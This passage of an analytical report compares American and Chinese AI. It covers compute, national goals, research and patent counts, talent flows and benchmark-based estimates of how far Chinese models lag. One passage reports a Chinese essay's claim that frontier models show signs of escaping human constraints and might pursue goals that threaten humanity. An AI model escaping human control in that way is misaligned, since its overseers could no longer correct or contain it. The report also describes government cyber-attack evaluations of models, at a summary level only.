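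Anthropic attributes such results to smuggled chips, rented data centres outside China and distillation. The part about compute has support, as people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that Chinese labs still trained frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they accessed through offshore partners. This supports the claim that compute matters, but not the expectation that China would have to do without it. Anthropic's explanation also makes it harder to test the view that chips hold China back, since supporters of that view can put any good Chinese model down to a loophole.

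A fair test would therefore need a Chinese lab whose compute outsiders could check. The view would be wrong if that lab kept up with the best American models over several releases, using a tenth of their compute or less and without copying their outputs. It would also be in doubt if the American advantage in compute kept growing for two or three years but China's lag in capability did not.

Chip sales may provide another test of whether a lack of chips is holding China back. Amodei called the plan to sell Nvidia's H200 to China "crazy" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). By November 2026 the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee cited in a Reuters headline that CFR lists. Approval doesn't guarantee delivery, but if Chinese labs receive large numbers of these chips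 and come no closer to the American frontier, then capital, data or a reluctance to take risks was holding them back more than hardware.

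## The case that the two countries are pursuing different goals

The third group of analysts thinks the United States is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, while Beijing wants cheap AI in as many factories, hospitals and offices as possible. People who call China a peer or a strong second usually assume that both countries are competing for the same goal.

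Some people who used to describe the contest differently now hold this view. Eric Schmidt called China a full-spectrum peer in 2020, but he and Selina Xu have since argued that AGI distracts American technology companies while China concentrates on near-term uses, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

### Several races instead of one

Kyle Chan argues most directly that the two countries have different aims. In his April 2026 testimony to Congress, he said that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to speed up many sectors, and that AGI is not their goal. In a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He explained that Chinese officials take AI very seriously but see it much as they saw the internet, as something that becomes more powerful the further it spreads.

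Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, lists efficiency, adoption and physical integration as the areas where Chinese developers are competing. They gain efficiency partly through quantization, which stores a model's parameters as shorter, less precise numbers. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the data a chip must read for each token, so the slower Ascend 950 could run a 100-billion-parameter model for one user at up to 32 tokens a second instead of 16. This makes slow memory less of a handicap for anyone using Chinese chips. But American labs use quantization too, and a lab trying to reach AGI with too few chips would do the same, so efficiency is weak evidence of a different goal.

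The use of AI in physical machines is better evidence that the two countries have different goals. Chan expects China to innovate faster in robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, although he considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving cars. China has the largest supply chain for robot parts and the largest manufacturing industry to use the robots in. Companies can collect data from working robots, use it to train better ones, and sell more of them.

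Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, argued against a single ranking of the two countries in a Foreign Affairs essay, *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He divided the competition into four areas: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards other countries use, and the integration of AI into physical systems. A lead in one area does not automatically produce a lead in the others. Kahl put American companies' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70% and Chinese companies' at around 10%, but still thought the most plausible outcome was "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different areas.

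Such an outcome could make the two countries equally powerful even if China had weaker models and worse chips. That depends on how much power a country gains from each area. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has the most developed theory of this.

### Ding's argument from history

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that general-purpose technologies matter more to a country's rise than new, fast-growing industries do. The common view is that countries rise by dominating such industries and taking the profits before rivals catch up. General-purpose technologies keep improving and have uses in many industries, but they raise productivity across an economy only after companies have adopted them and reorganised their work, which has usually taken decades. In his view, the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most, even if another country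 invented it.

One of his cases is the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States passed Britain in output per worker and became the leading economy. Germany led in science and new industries, but that was not enough for it to replace Britain. Its companies made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes by the end of the period, and its scientists won far more Nobel prizes than Americans did.

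Ding traces the American success to machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. American gunmakers used them to produce parts so uniform that one could replace another. Manufacturers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars took up the same methods, and improvements in one industry helped the next. Spreading these methods depended more on many competent engineers than on a few brilliant scientists. American colleges and technical institutes trained the engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, which helped industries adopt each other's methods. Electricity was also a general-purpose technology, but most American factories reorganised around electric motors too late for it to explain how the country overtook Britain.

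China today resembles the United States of 1900 in some ways, with a huge home market and manufacturing industry. But Ding has argued that China is much weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, and that the United States has a broader system for training AI engineers. His theory therefore supports Beijing's choice of goal without implying that China will achieve it. CSIS also finds it unclear whether China has an advantage in spreading AI, because surveys of the two countries contradict one another.

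The theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and the United States had other advantages over Britain and Germany, such as abundant natural resources. None of the earlier technologies could do research, so AI might not follow the same pattern.

### What Chinese leaders and companies say they want

Official documents support Chan's description of Beijing's priorities, though they also allow for more ambitious research. In August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, said that applications would lead the development of AI under the 2026–2030 plan, according to *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间* (Zhao and Zhou, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua. But the ministry also promised support for advanced training chips and for world models, which predict how physical surroundings will respond to an action. A month earlier, an official of China's planning agency listed five priorities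 for AI, with independent innovation in models, compute and data first and applications second, according to Yicai's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026).

The five-year plan, published in March 2026, calls on China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and in 2017 it was safe to read it that way. But the new plan lists it separately from general-purpose models, as Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" because the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI and the leadership wants AI to solve many more immediate problems.

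Beijing's decisions about chips are stronger evidence of its goals than its plans are. When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, China limited imports of the chip to protect its own chip industry, as Chan notes. If Beijing were convinced that the first country to reach AGI would win everything, it would probably have bought as many H200s as it could.

China's leading AI companies are more openly interested in AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told prospective investors that AGI was a primary goal and that he would not chase short-term revenue, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has also said in interviews that his company is aiming for AGI. Chan treats Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions, but they run some of the labs that build China's best models.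 The state is also helping to fund DeepSeek. China's national AI fund invested in the company's first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026, according to the investment-research firm Sacra.

Investment in robots fits either goal, because a factory robot could help cope with a shrinking workforce, supply training data for AGI, or both. Qian writes that many Chinese researchers think human-level intelligence requires contact with the physical world. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), describes a system that predicts what will happen, acts, and learns from the result. Qian suspects that the chip shortage made this theory more attractive, because it gives China's manufacturing strength a larger role than raw compute.

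In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that took the possibility of much more powerful AI seriously. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also said that during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves extremely quickly, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

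Qing Yuan's essay is evidence that people close to the leadership see AI as more than a better industrial tool, but not that Beijing wants to cause an intelligence explosion. Qing Yuan presented such an explosion as a danger that called for international cooperation, and also urged countries to get the full value of AI in the real economy. But officials who think an explosion is possible have a reason to change their priorities if they come to believe that the United States is close to one.

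The claim about American aims also needs qualifying, because most of the money comes from companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned $53 billion over three years, according to Chan. Washington has encouraged the pursuit of very powerful AI, and in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao responded that heavy American spending had yet to raise productivity much outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews (*Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

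The two governments therefore do have different priorities, but their leading labs have much more similar ambitions.

### What if AI automates AI research?

If Beijing has chosen a different goal, it may be the wrong one. Many people at American labs expect AI to take over AI research. Once models are good enough at coding and research, a company can use them to build better models, which are then even better at research. Qian notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman is aiming for AI that can build its own successor in 2028. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think continued scaling would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

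A small lead could then matter a great deal. Suppose two labs advance at the same speed, one six months behind the other. When the leader's models become able to do research, the leader starts to progress three times as fast. In the six months the follower needs to reach that point, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 18 months. If the follower then also speeds up threefold, it remains six months behind, but the gap in ability is three times as large as before. The gap would keep growing if the leader continued to accelerate or if the follower had too little compute to run as many automated researchers. The leading country might then design better weapons, software and robots than a rival that had spent years putting weaker AI into its factories.

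How fast this would happen is very uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers an intelligence explosion possible but reports several doubts. One is that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI. Others think spies would soon steal whatever gave the leader its advantage.

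These doubts are more convincing for factories and armies than for software, because a company can copy a better model in minutes but needs years to build a chip plant. The decades of slow adoption that Ding describes also might not repeat with AI, since AI could do some of the work of adoption itself, such as rewriting a company's old software.

Defenders of the view that the goals differ could also reply that China would not miss an intelligence explosion. Qian reports that MiniMax, a Chinese lab, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But this reply gives up much of the original claim, because if labs in both countries are trying to automate AI research, they are in the same race and the American advantage in compute becomes very important. The view is much easier to defend if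 automated research speeds up progress gradually, leaving time for wide use to bring benefits.

### Signs that the goals are the same

The claim that the two countries are pursuing different goals would be wrong if Beijing began concentrating scarce chips in one or two labs for the largest possible training runs, leaving fewer for industry. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, but they worry that American talk of a race could provoke it to start.

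A large increase in China's chip supply would also help show whether the two countries have different goals. Chan attributes China's approach partly to government policy and partly to shortages of compute and capital. If Chinese companies had plenty of compute and capital and spent them as American companies do, the apparent difference in goals would turn out to be mostly a result of scarcity, as people who see China as a strong second would expect.

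The argument against a single ranking could fail even if the two countries' goals differ. If American companies and armed forces also got more out of AI than their Chinese counterparts, the United States would lead on both countries' goals. If American labs automated most of their research and then pulled rapidly away from Chinese labs in every important capability, China's wider use of AI would do little to make up for the gap.

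Outsiders will learn more from how companies use their compute than from what they say about AGI. Qian points out that Chinese labs can build self-improving systems without calling them that. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, has published work on a system that feeds records of its own actions back into its training. It presented the work as a contribution to the government's programme for putting AI to use.

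## What counts of papers, citations and patents show

Allison and Schmidt pointed to patents and highly cited papers when they called China a peer in 2020, and most such counts have since moved further in China's favour. These counts are the easiest part of the argument from breadth to check. But different ways of counting the same papers can put different countries first, and some counts depend on how universities and governments reward people as well as on the quality of the work.

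### The main figures

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, collects the most widely quoted figures.

| Measure | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI publications | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI publications | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
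| AI patents granted | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations of AI patents in later patents | 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 30 | 50 |

China's advantage in AI papers shrinks as the measure becomes more selective. In 2024 China had 2.4 times as many AI publications as the United States and 1.6 times as many citations, but fewer of the 100 most-cited papers. America's lead on that list fell from 31 papers in 2021 (64 to 33) to five in 2024. The list can still change as newer papers gain citations. Stanford HAI also counts Hong Kong separately from mainland China, and combining the two might put China first.

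The publication shares are inexact because Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the 2024 publications. If those publications were split among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China's share would be about 29% and the American share about 12%. The American share fell by three percentage points in the year the unassigned share jumped, so missing addresses may explain part of the fall. The index also leaves out everything Chinese researchers publish in Chinese.

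Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for reasons such as record results, historical importance or many citations. This count comes closest to what most people mean by leading in AI, but it gives every model on the list the same weight, so a company that releases many models can outscore one that concentrates on a few. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, counts the most-cited 10% of papers in each of 74 technologies. According to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), China published the most of these papers in 69 technologies between 2021 and 2025, up from 66 in the previous five-year period. Until this update, the United States had narrowly led in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced language models.

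ASPI also sees a high risk of a Chinese "monopoly" in four AI technologies, including machine learning, meaning that China publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as the next country and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. The word "monopoly" is misleading, since anyone can read a published paper. ASPI describes its tracker as a measure of research effort that points to a country's future technological level, not its current one.

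China also ranks first in the Nature Index, which covers the natural and health sciences in general. According to Research Information's *China extends lead in Nature Index global research rankings*, China's output in the index grew by 22.4% between 2024 and 2025, but the United States still led in health sciences.

### How the method can decide the ranking

About 60% of AI papers involve more than one institution and 29.9% involve international collaboration, according to *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网). Anyone ranking countries has to decide how to credit the international papers. Whole counting gives each contributing country one point per paper, while fractional counting divides one point among them.

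Suppose there are only ten papers. Chinese institutions wrote four of them alone, and an American institution wrote one alone. Each of the other five has two authors, one at an American institution and one at a European institution.

| Method | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting, by institution | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Fractional counting, by institution | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Fractional counting, by where the author took a first degree | 6.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

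The United States comes first under whole counting because it took part in the most papers, while China comes first under fractional counting because it did more of the work in total. The last row shows that China's lead on the same papers becomes very large if the five researchers with American employers on the joint papers all took their first degrees in China and everyone else studied where they now work.

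Stanford HAI uses whole counting, which gives a full credit to every country with an author on a paper. This favours countries whose researchers often work with foreigners. The ten countries and territories it lists for 2024 have 155 credits in total for the 100 most-cited papers.

Other counts credit only one author, such as the corresponding author, who handles questions about the work. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that publishes much of the world's computer science, published about 40,000 articles in 2025. The corresponding author was in China for 40% of them, double the figure for 2020, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). This method gives a good idea of who runs projects but doesn't credit the other partners.

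A count of all AI publications consists largely of work outside the field's main venues. In most sciences the best work appears in journals, but AI researchers present much of theirs at conferences such as NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious. Stanford HAI found about 124,000 journal articles on AI in 2024 and 62,000 conference papers. But China has also risen at NeurIPS, where The Economist found that in 2025, for the first time, more papers had lead authors based in China than in either the United States or Europe.

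The choice of topic also affects citations. Caixin's report describes Chinese research as the most concentrated on popular subjects and American research as broader. More researchers might cite a paper on a popular subject, so concentration probably raises China's citation counts. Breadth may be more useful if the next big advance comes from an unfashionable idea, and Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to do better in that case.

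A country's share can also fall without the country doing less research. The American share of authors in the top 5% of journals, across all fields, fell from about 58% in 1980 to 24% in the early 2020s, according to NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026). Over four decades, other countries can build up their universities and gain share while American output keeps growing.

### Citations from compatriots

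Researchers everywhere cite people from their own country more often than that country's size would predict. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured how much this home bias affects China's position. They examined 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021, and more than 200 million citations of those articles. They divided the credit for each paper according to its authors' addresses.

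China received 57.2% of its citations from China, and the United States received 37.1% of its citations from home. Large countries have more potential citers, so Qiu and colleagues subtracted each country's share of the world's papers:

home bias = (home citations ÷ all citations received) − (the country's papers ÷ the world's papers)

China's bias was 42.3 percentage points, compared with 15.9 for the United States. China had the largest bias of any country in 18 of the 20 fields, and neither geographical distance nor language explained it.

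They then reduced each country's home citations to the level its size predicts. This cuts China's total by 42.3%, from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million, and the American total from 81 million to about 68 million. China drops from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

The corrected ranking is of little use for judging AI today, because it covers all the sciences, excludes conferences, and adds up citations of papers going back to 2000, when Chinese researchers wrote only 1.1% of the articles in these journals. By 2021 they wrote 25.8% of all the articles and 42.5% of those in computer science. The more useful finding for AI is that a raw citation count probably overstates China's standing.

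How much citation counts overstate China's research standing depends on why Chinese researchers cite one another. Qiu et al. suggest that these researchers may want to please powerful colleagues, but did not test this. They found that in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to link papers on the same topic, which supports giving domestic citations less weight.

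Foreign citations can be biased too. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants?*, by the economists Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, found that American chemists cited Chinese papers 28% less often than papers of similar quality from other countries. If the same is true in AI, a count that excludes most domestic citations underrates Chinese work.

### Rewards for publishing and reasons for secrecy

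Chinese universities used to pay researchers cash for papers in prominent international journals, and promotions depended heavily on the number of papers. In February 2020 the ministries of education and science told universities to stop the cash payments and rely less on publication counts. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists still often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, so they have a stronger reason to submit their work to NeurIPS than engineers at American companies do.

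Subsidies also increased the number of Chinese patents. For years, local governments helped pay for applications and rewarded successful ones. In 2021 China's patent office ordered subsidies for applications to end by the middle of that year and all other patent subsidies to end by 2025, so some remained when China granted its 2024 patents. China also led per person in 2024, granting 7.0 AI patents per 100,000 people compared with 4.7 in the United States, so its larger population does not explain its lead.

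A patent gives protection only in the country or region that grants it. Applying abroad is expensive, so companies tend to do it for inventions they expect to be valuable there. Chinese applicants file fewer than 10% of their patents internationally, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG. That is a reason to doubt the average Chinese patent's value abroad, though a patent on a product sold only in China can still be worth a lot.

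Citation data on patent quality are mixed. After ten years, 44% of Chinese AI patents had no citations from later patents, compared with 19% of American ones. But the American lead in patent citations is partly due to age, since the United States held a much larger share of new AI patents in 2015 and older patents have had more time to be cited. Stanford HAI also found that American applicants often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese applicants cite American ones far less.

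Secrecy lowers American paper counts. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, but their share of the 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models. Companies write about a quarter of American AI papers and 18% of Chinese ones, so a general move towards secrecy would reduce the American count more than the Chinese one. The Economist adds that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, whereas Chinese companies' habit of releasing open models may encourage their staff to publish.

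If Chinese labs become more secretive, as Fedasiuk expects, China's count of important papers could fall while its models continue to improve.

### Where top researchers trained and where they work

Counting researchers avoids some of these problems, but most studies of elite AI talent still define it by papers at NeurIPS. The newest, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), tracked 10,280 researchers with papers at the 2025 conference. Nearly 60% earned their first degree in China and 13% in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma.

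China has also overtaken the United States as a place where top AI researchers work. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives Ma and Yang's figures for 2022 and 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) gives the results of earlier studies by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank.

| Conference year | Working in China | Working in the United States | Figures from |
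|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11% | 59% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 28% | 42% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 27.1% | 46.4% | The Information |
| 2025 | 40.6% | 34.2% | The Information |
| 2025 | 37% | 32% | The Economist |

Studies of the same conference differ by a few points, but the change since 2019 is much larger than that.

Most of China's gain in AI talent comes from young researchers who never leave the country. In 2025, 69% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked there, up from 57% in 2022. Few established researchers have gone back. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 researchers who had taken first degrees in China and were working in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, so losing one researcher can matter more than a shift of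 several percentage points.

The United States still depends on Chinese talent. The Economist found that about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, about the same share as had an American one. China's leading labs have become less dependent on American training. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), traced the careers of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 53.5% had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. But the 80 who had once worked or studied at an American institution were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China.

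Broader definitions of talent give very different totals. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Stanford HAI's data include more than 220,000 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States, nearly 16 times Digital Science's US count. Stanford HAI's report concludes that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but its data exclude China.

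ASPI got a different result when it looked at who wrote the most-cited papers in all 74 technologies. The United States employed the largest share of these researchers, for both the top 1% and the top 10% of papers, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). ASPI relied on profiles that researchers create for themselves, so it missed anyone without one. The result covers far more than AI and does not contradict the NeurIPS figures, but it is a reason not to extend them to technology in general.

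NeurIPS will also become a worse measure if Chinese researchers stop submitting papers to it. A scientist on the conference's 2026 organising committee wrote on Chinese social media, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others," The Wire China reported.

### From research to national power

Counts of papers and citations are good evidence that China has a very large number of capable AI researchers, which the argument from breadth requires. They are much weaker evidence of parity of access. Both countries can use a published method, so a country gains no exclusive ability by publishing more. Labs gain exclusive abilities from work they keep secret, which these counts leave out.

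These counts are even weaker evidence of parity of supply, since a country can lead in research on a product it cannot yet make well. In a Nature news story reposted as e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a researcher named Lin gives the example of advanced aircraft engines. China ranks first in ASPI's count for that technology and has large state-owned aerospace companies, but Lin does not think its engines have matched its research. Chipmaking also depends on manufacturing experience that engineers cannot get from papers.

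Patents would matter more to the balance of power if they gave Chinese companies control over technology that foreign companies need, but few patents can do this while Chinese applicants file so few abroad. The count of notable models is more relevant to parity of access, because it shows that several organisations in each country can build important systems. It does not measure how good the best systems are or how long a Chinese lab takes to match an American one.

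Talent has the clearest link to RAND's definition of a peer, which requires that a country can replace what it uses up in a long contest. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. China's research workforce should therefore keep growing even if few people return from abroad.

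## How far Chinese AI models are behind American ones

China's growing supply of researchers gives it parity of access only if its labs use that talent to build models close to the best American ones. Estimates of the capability lag in 2026 range from a few weeks, in Fedasiuk's essay on Kimi K3, to 12 to 18 months, in the unconfirmed DeepSeek minutes. Most organisations that tested or scored the models estimated four to eight months. Their estimates differ because they used different tests, assessed different Chinese models and converted scores into months differently.

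### How CAISI measures the gap

In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had released the open-weight model a week earlier.

CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner who uses it works out how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

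p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it.

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels δ, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800:

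odds ratio = 10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 thus had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could plausibly be from 11 to 18. The resulting gap in their success rates depends on how hard the task is.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 20% | 78% |
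| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

On easy tests the two models look almost equal. In three mathematics competitions for school students, V4 Pro solved 96% or 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 96% to 100%. But on PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The eight-month figure comes from comparing V4 Pro with older American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

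A single score for each model obscures how the gap varies by subject. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. V4 Pro took only one abstract-reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, so that test counted for about a fifth of the result. V4 Pro scored 46% on it, against 79% for GPT-5.5. Someone who needs a model for science and mathematics would find V4 Pro much closer to the frontier than the eight-month gap suggests.

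### Public tests and private tests

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, on tests DeepSeek had chosen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used different tests and found the model eight months behind.

Two of CAISI's nine tests were not public, and V4 Pro did badly on both, scoring 16 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench and 17 points below it on ARC-AGI-2. But it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on a public test of scientific reasoning. Developers report the tests that suit their models. They may also train on material that resembles well-known tests, and copies of public questions can end up in the training data by accident.

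V4 Pro also did badly on a public collection of hacking puzzles, so the secrecy of other tests doesn't fully explain its low scores. CAISI estimated its score on the puzzles at 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro seems to have been weaker at long tasks that require using tools and recovering from mistakes, whether or not the tasks were public.

### Why a gap of "2.7%" means nothing

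The gap looks very small by one measure in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a website where users read two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The American model scored 1,503 points and the Chinese model 1,464.

Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the difference of 39 points predicts how often users will prefer each model:

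expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56%

The American model should win 56 of every 100 votes. The 2.7% gap is 39 divided by 1,464, so it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena score would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, but neither would change any expected win rate.

The American model's 56% share of user votes is a poor measure of the capability lag, because many everyday questions are easy enough for both models and users often cannot check whether a difficult answer is right. A Chinese model can win the other 44% and still fail at tasks that the American model completes.

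### The lag on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's scores, with data from 1 September 2026, allow a newer estimate. The table compares five Chinese models with American models that set a record on the index at release. Each lag is a range that starts from the record the Chinese model just missed and ends with the one it just beat.

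| Chinese model, 2026 | Score | American record it beat | Next record, which it missed | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, April | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.1–6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | 149.2 | o3-pro, June 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.6–10.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.3–6.0 |
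| GLM-5.2, June | 152.0 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.0–8.3 |
| Kimi K3, July | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4–5.4 |

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and K2.6 was more than three months closer to the frontier. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is sound for V4 Pro but probably too long for China's best model at the time.

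The ranges leave out measurement error. Epoch AI is 90% confident that Kimi K3's true score lies between 154.7 and 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of about three to eight months. The lag is therefore likely, but not certain, to have shrunk from the earlier average of seven months.

A lag is also shortest on the day a new Chinese model comes out. OpenAI first passed Kimi K3's level in March, and no Chinese model in the September data had passed K3, so the lag had grown to about six months by the start of September. Analysts who measure only on release days find a smaller gap than those who average over the whole year.

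A popular estimate of four months measures how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, not how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, got 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks AI can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy.

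Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is close to the gap between China and the United States. But the open–closed comparison leaves out closed Chinese models and can include open American ones. Epoch AI also put the average open–closed gap at eight points. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so eight points is nearly seven months of progress, and the four-month figure may be too favourable to open models.

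### Kimi K3 in the office and in a cyberattack

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third on one broad index, but seven American models scored higher than it on Epoch AI's index. Its results on narrower tests varied even more.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports one of the best results by a Chinese model in *Kimi K3* (2026). To test office work, it gave each model thousands of input files and asked for spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. Kimi K3 scored 1,543, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. All the test data were private, so the result is evidence against the idea that Chinese models do well only on questions their developers could have seen. But K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

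Two days later, British and American government testers published much worse results for Kimi K3. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

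The gap was wider still on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The most serious thing an attacker can do with such a flaw is run any code they like on the target. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

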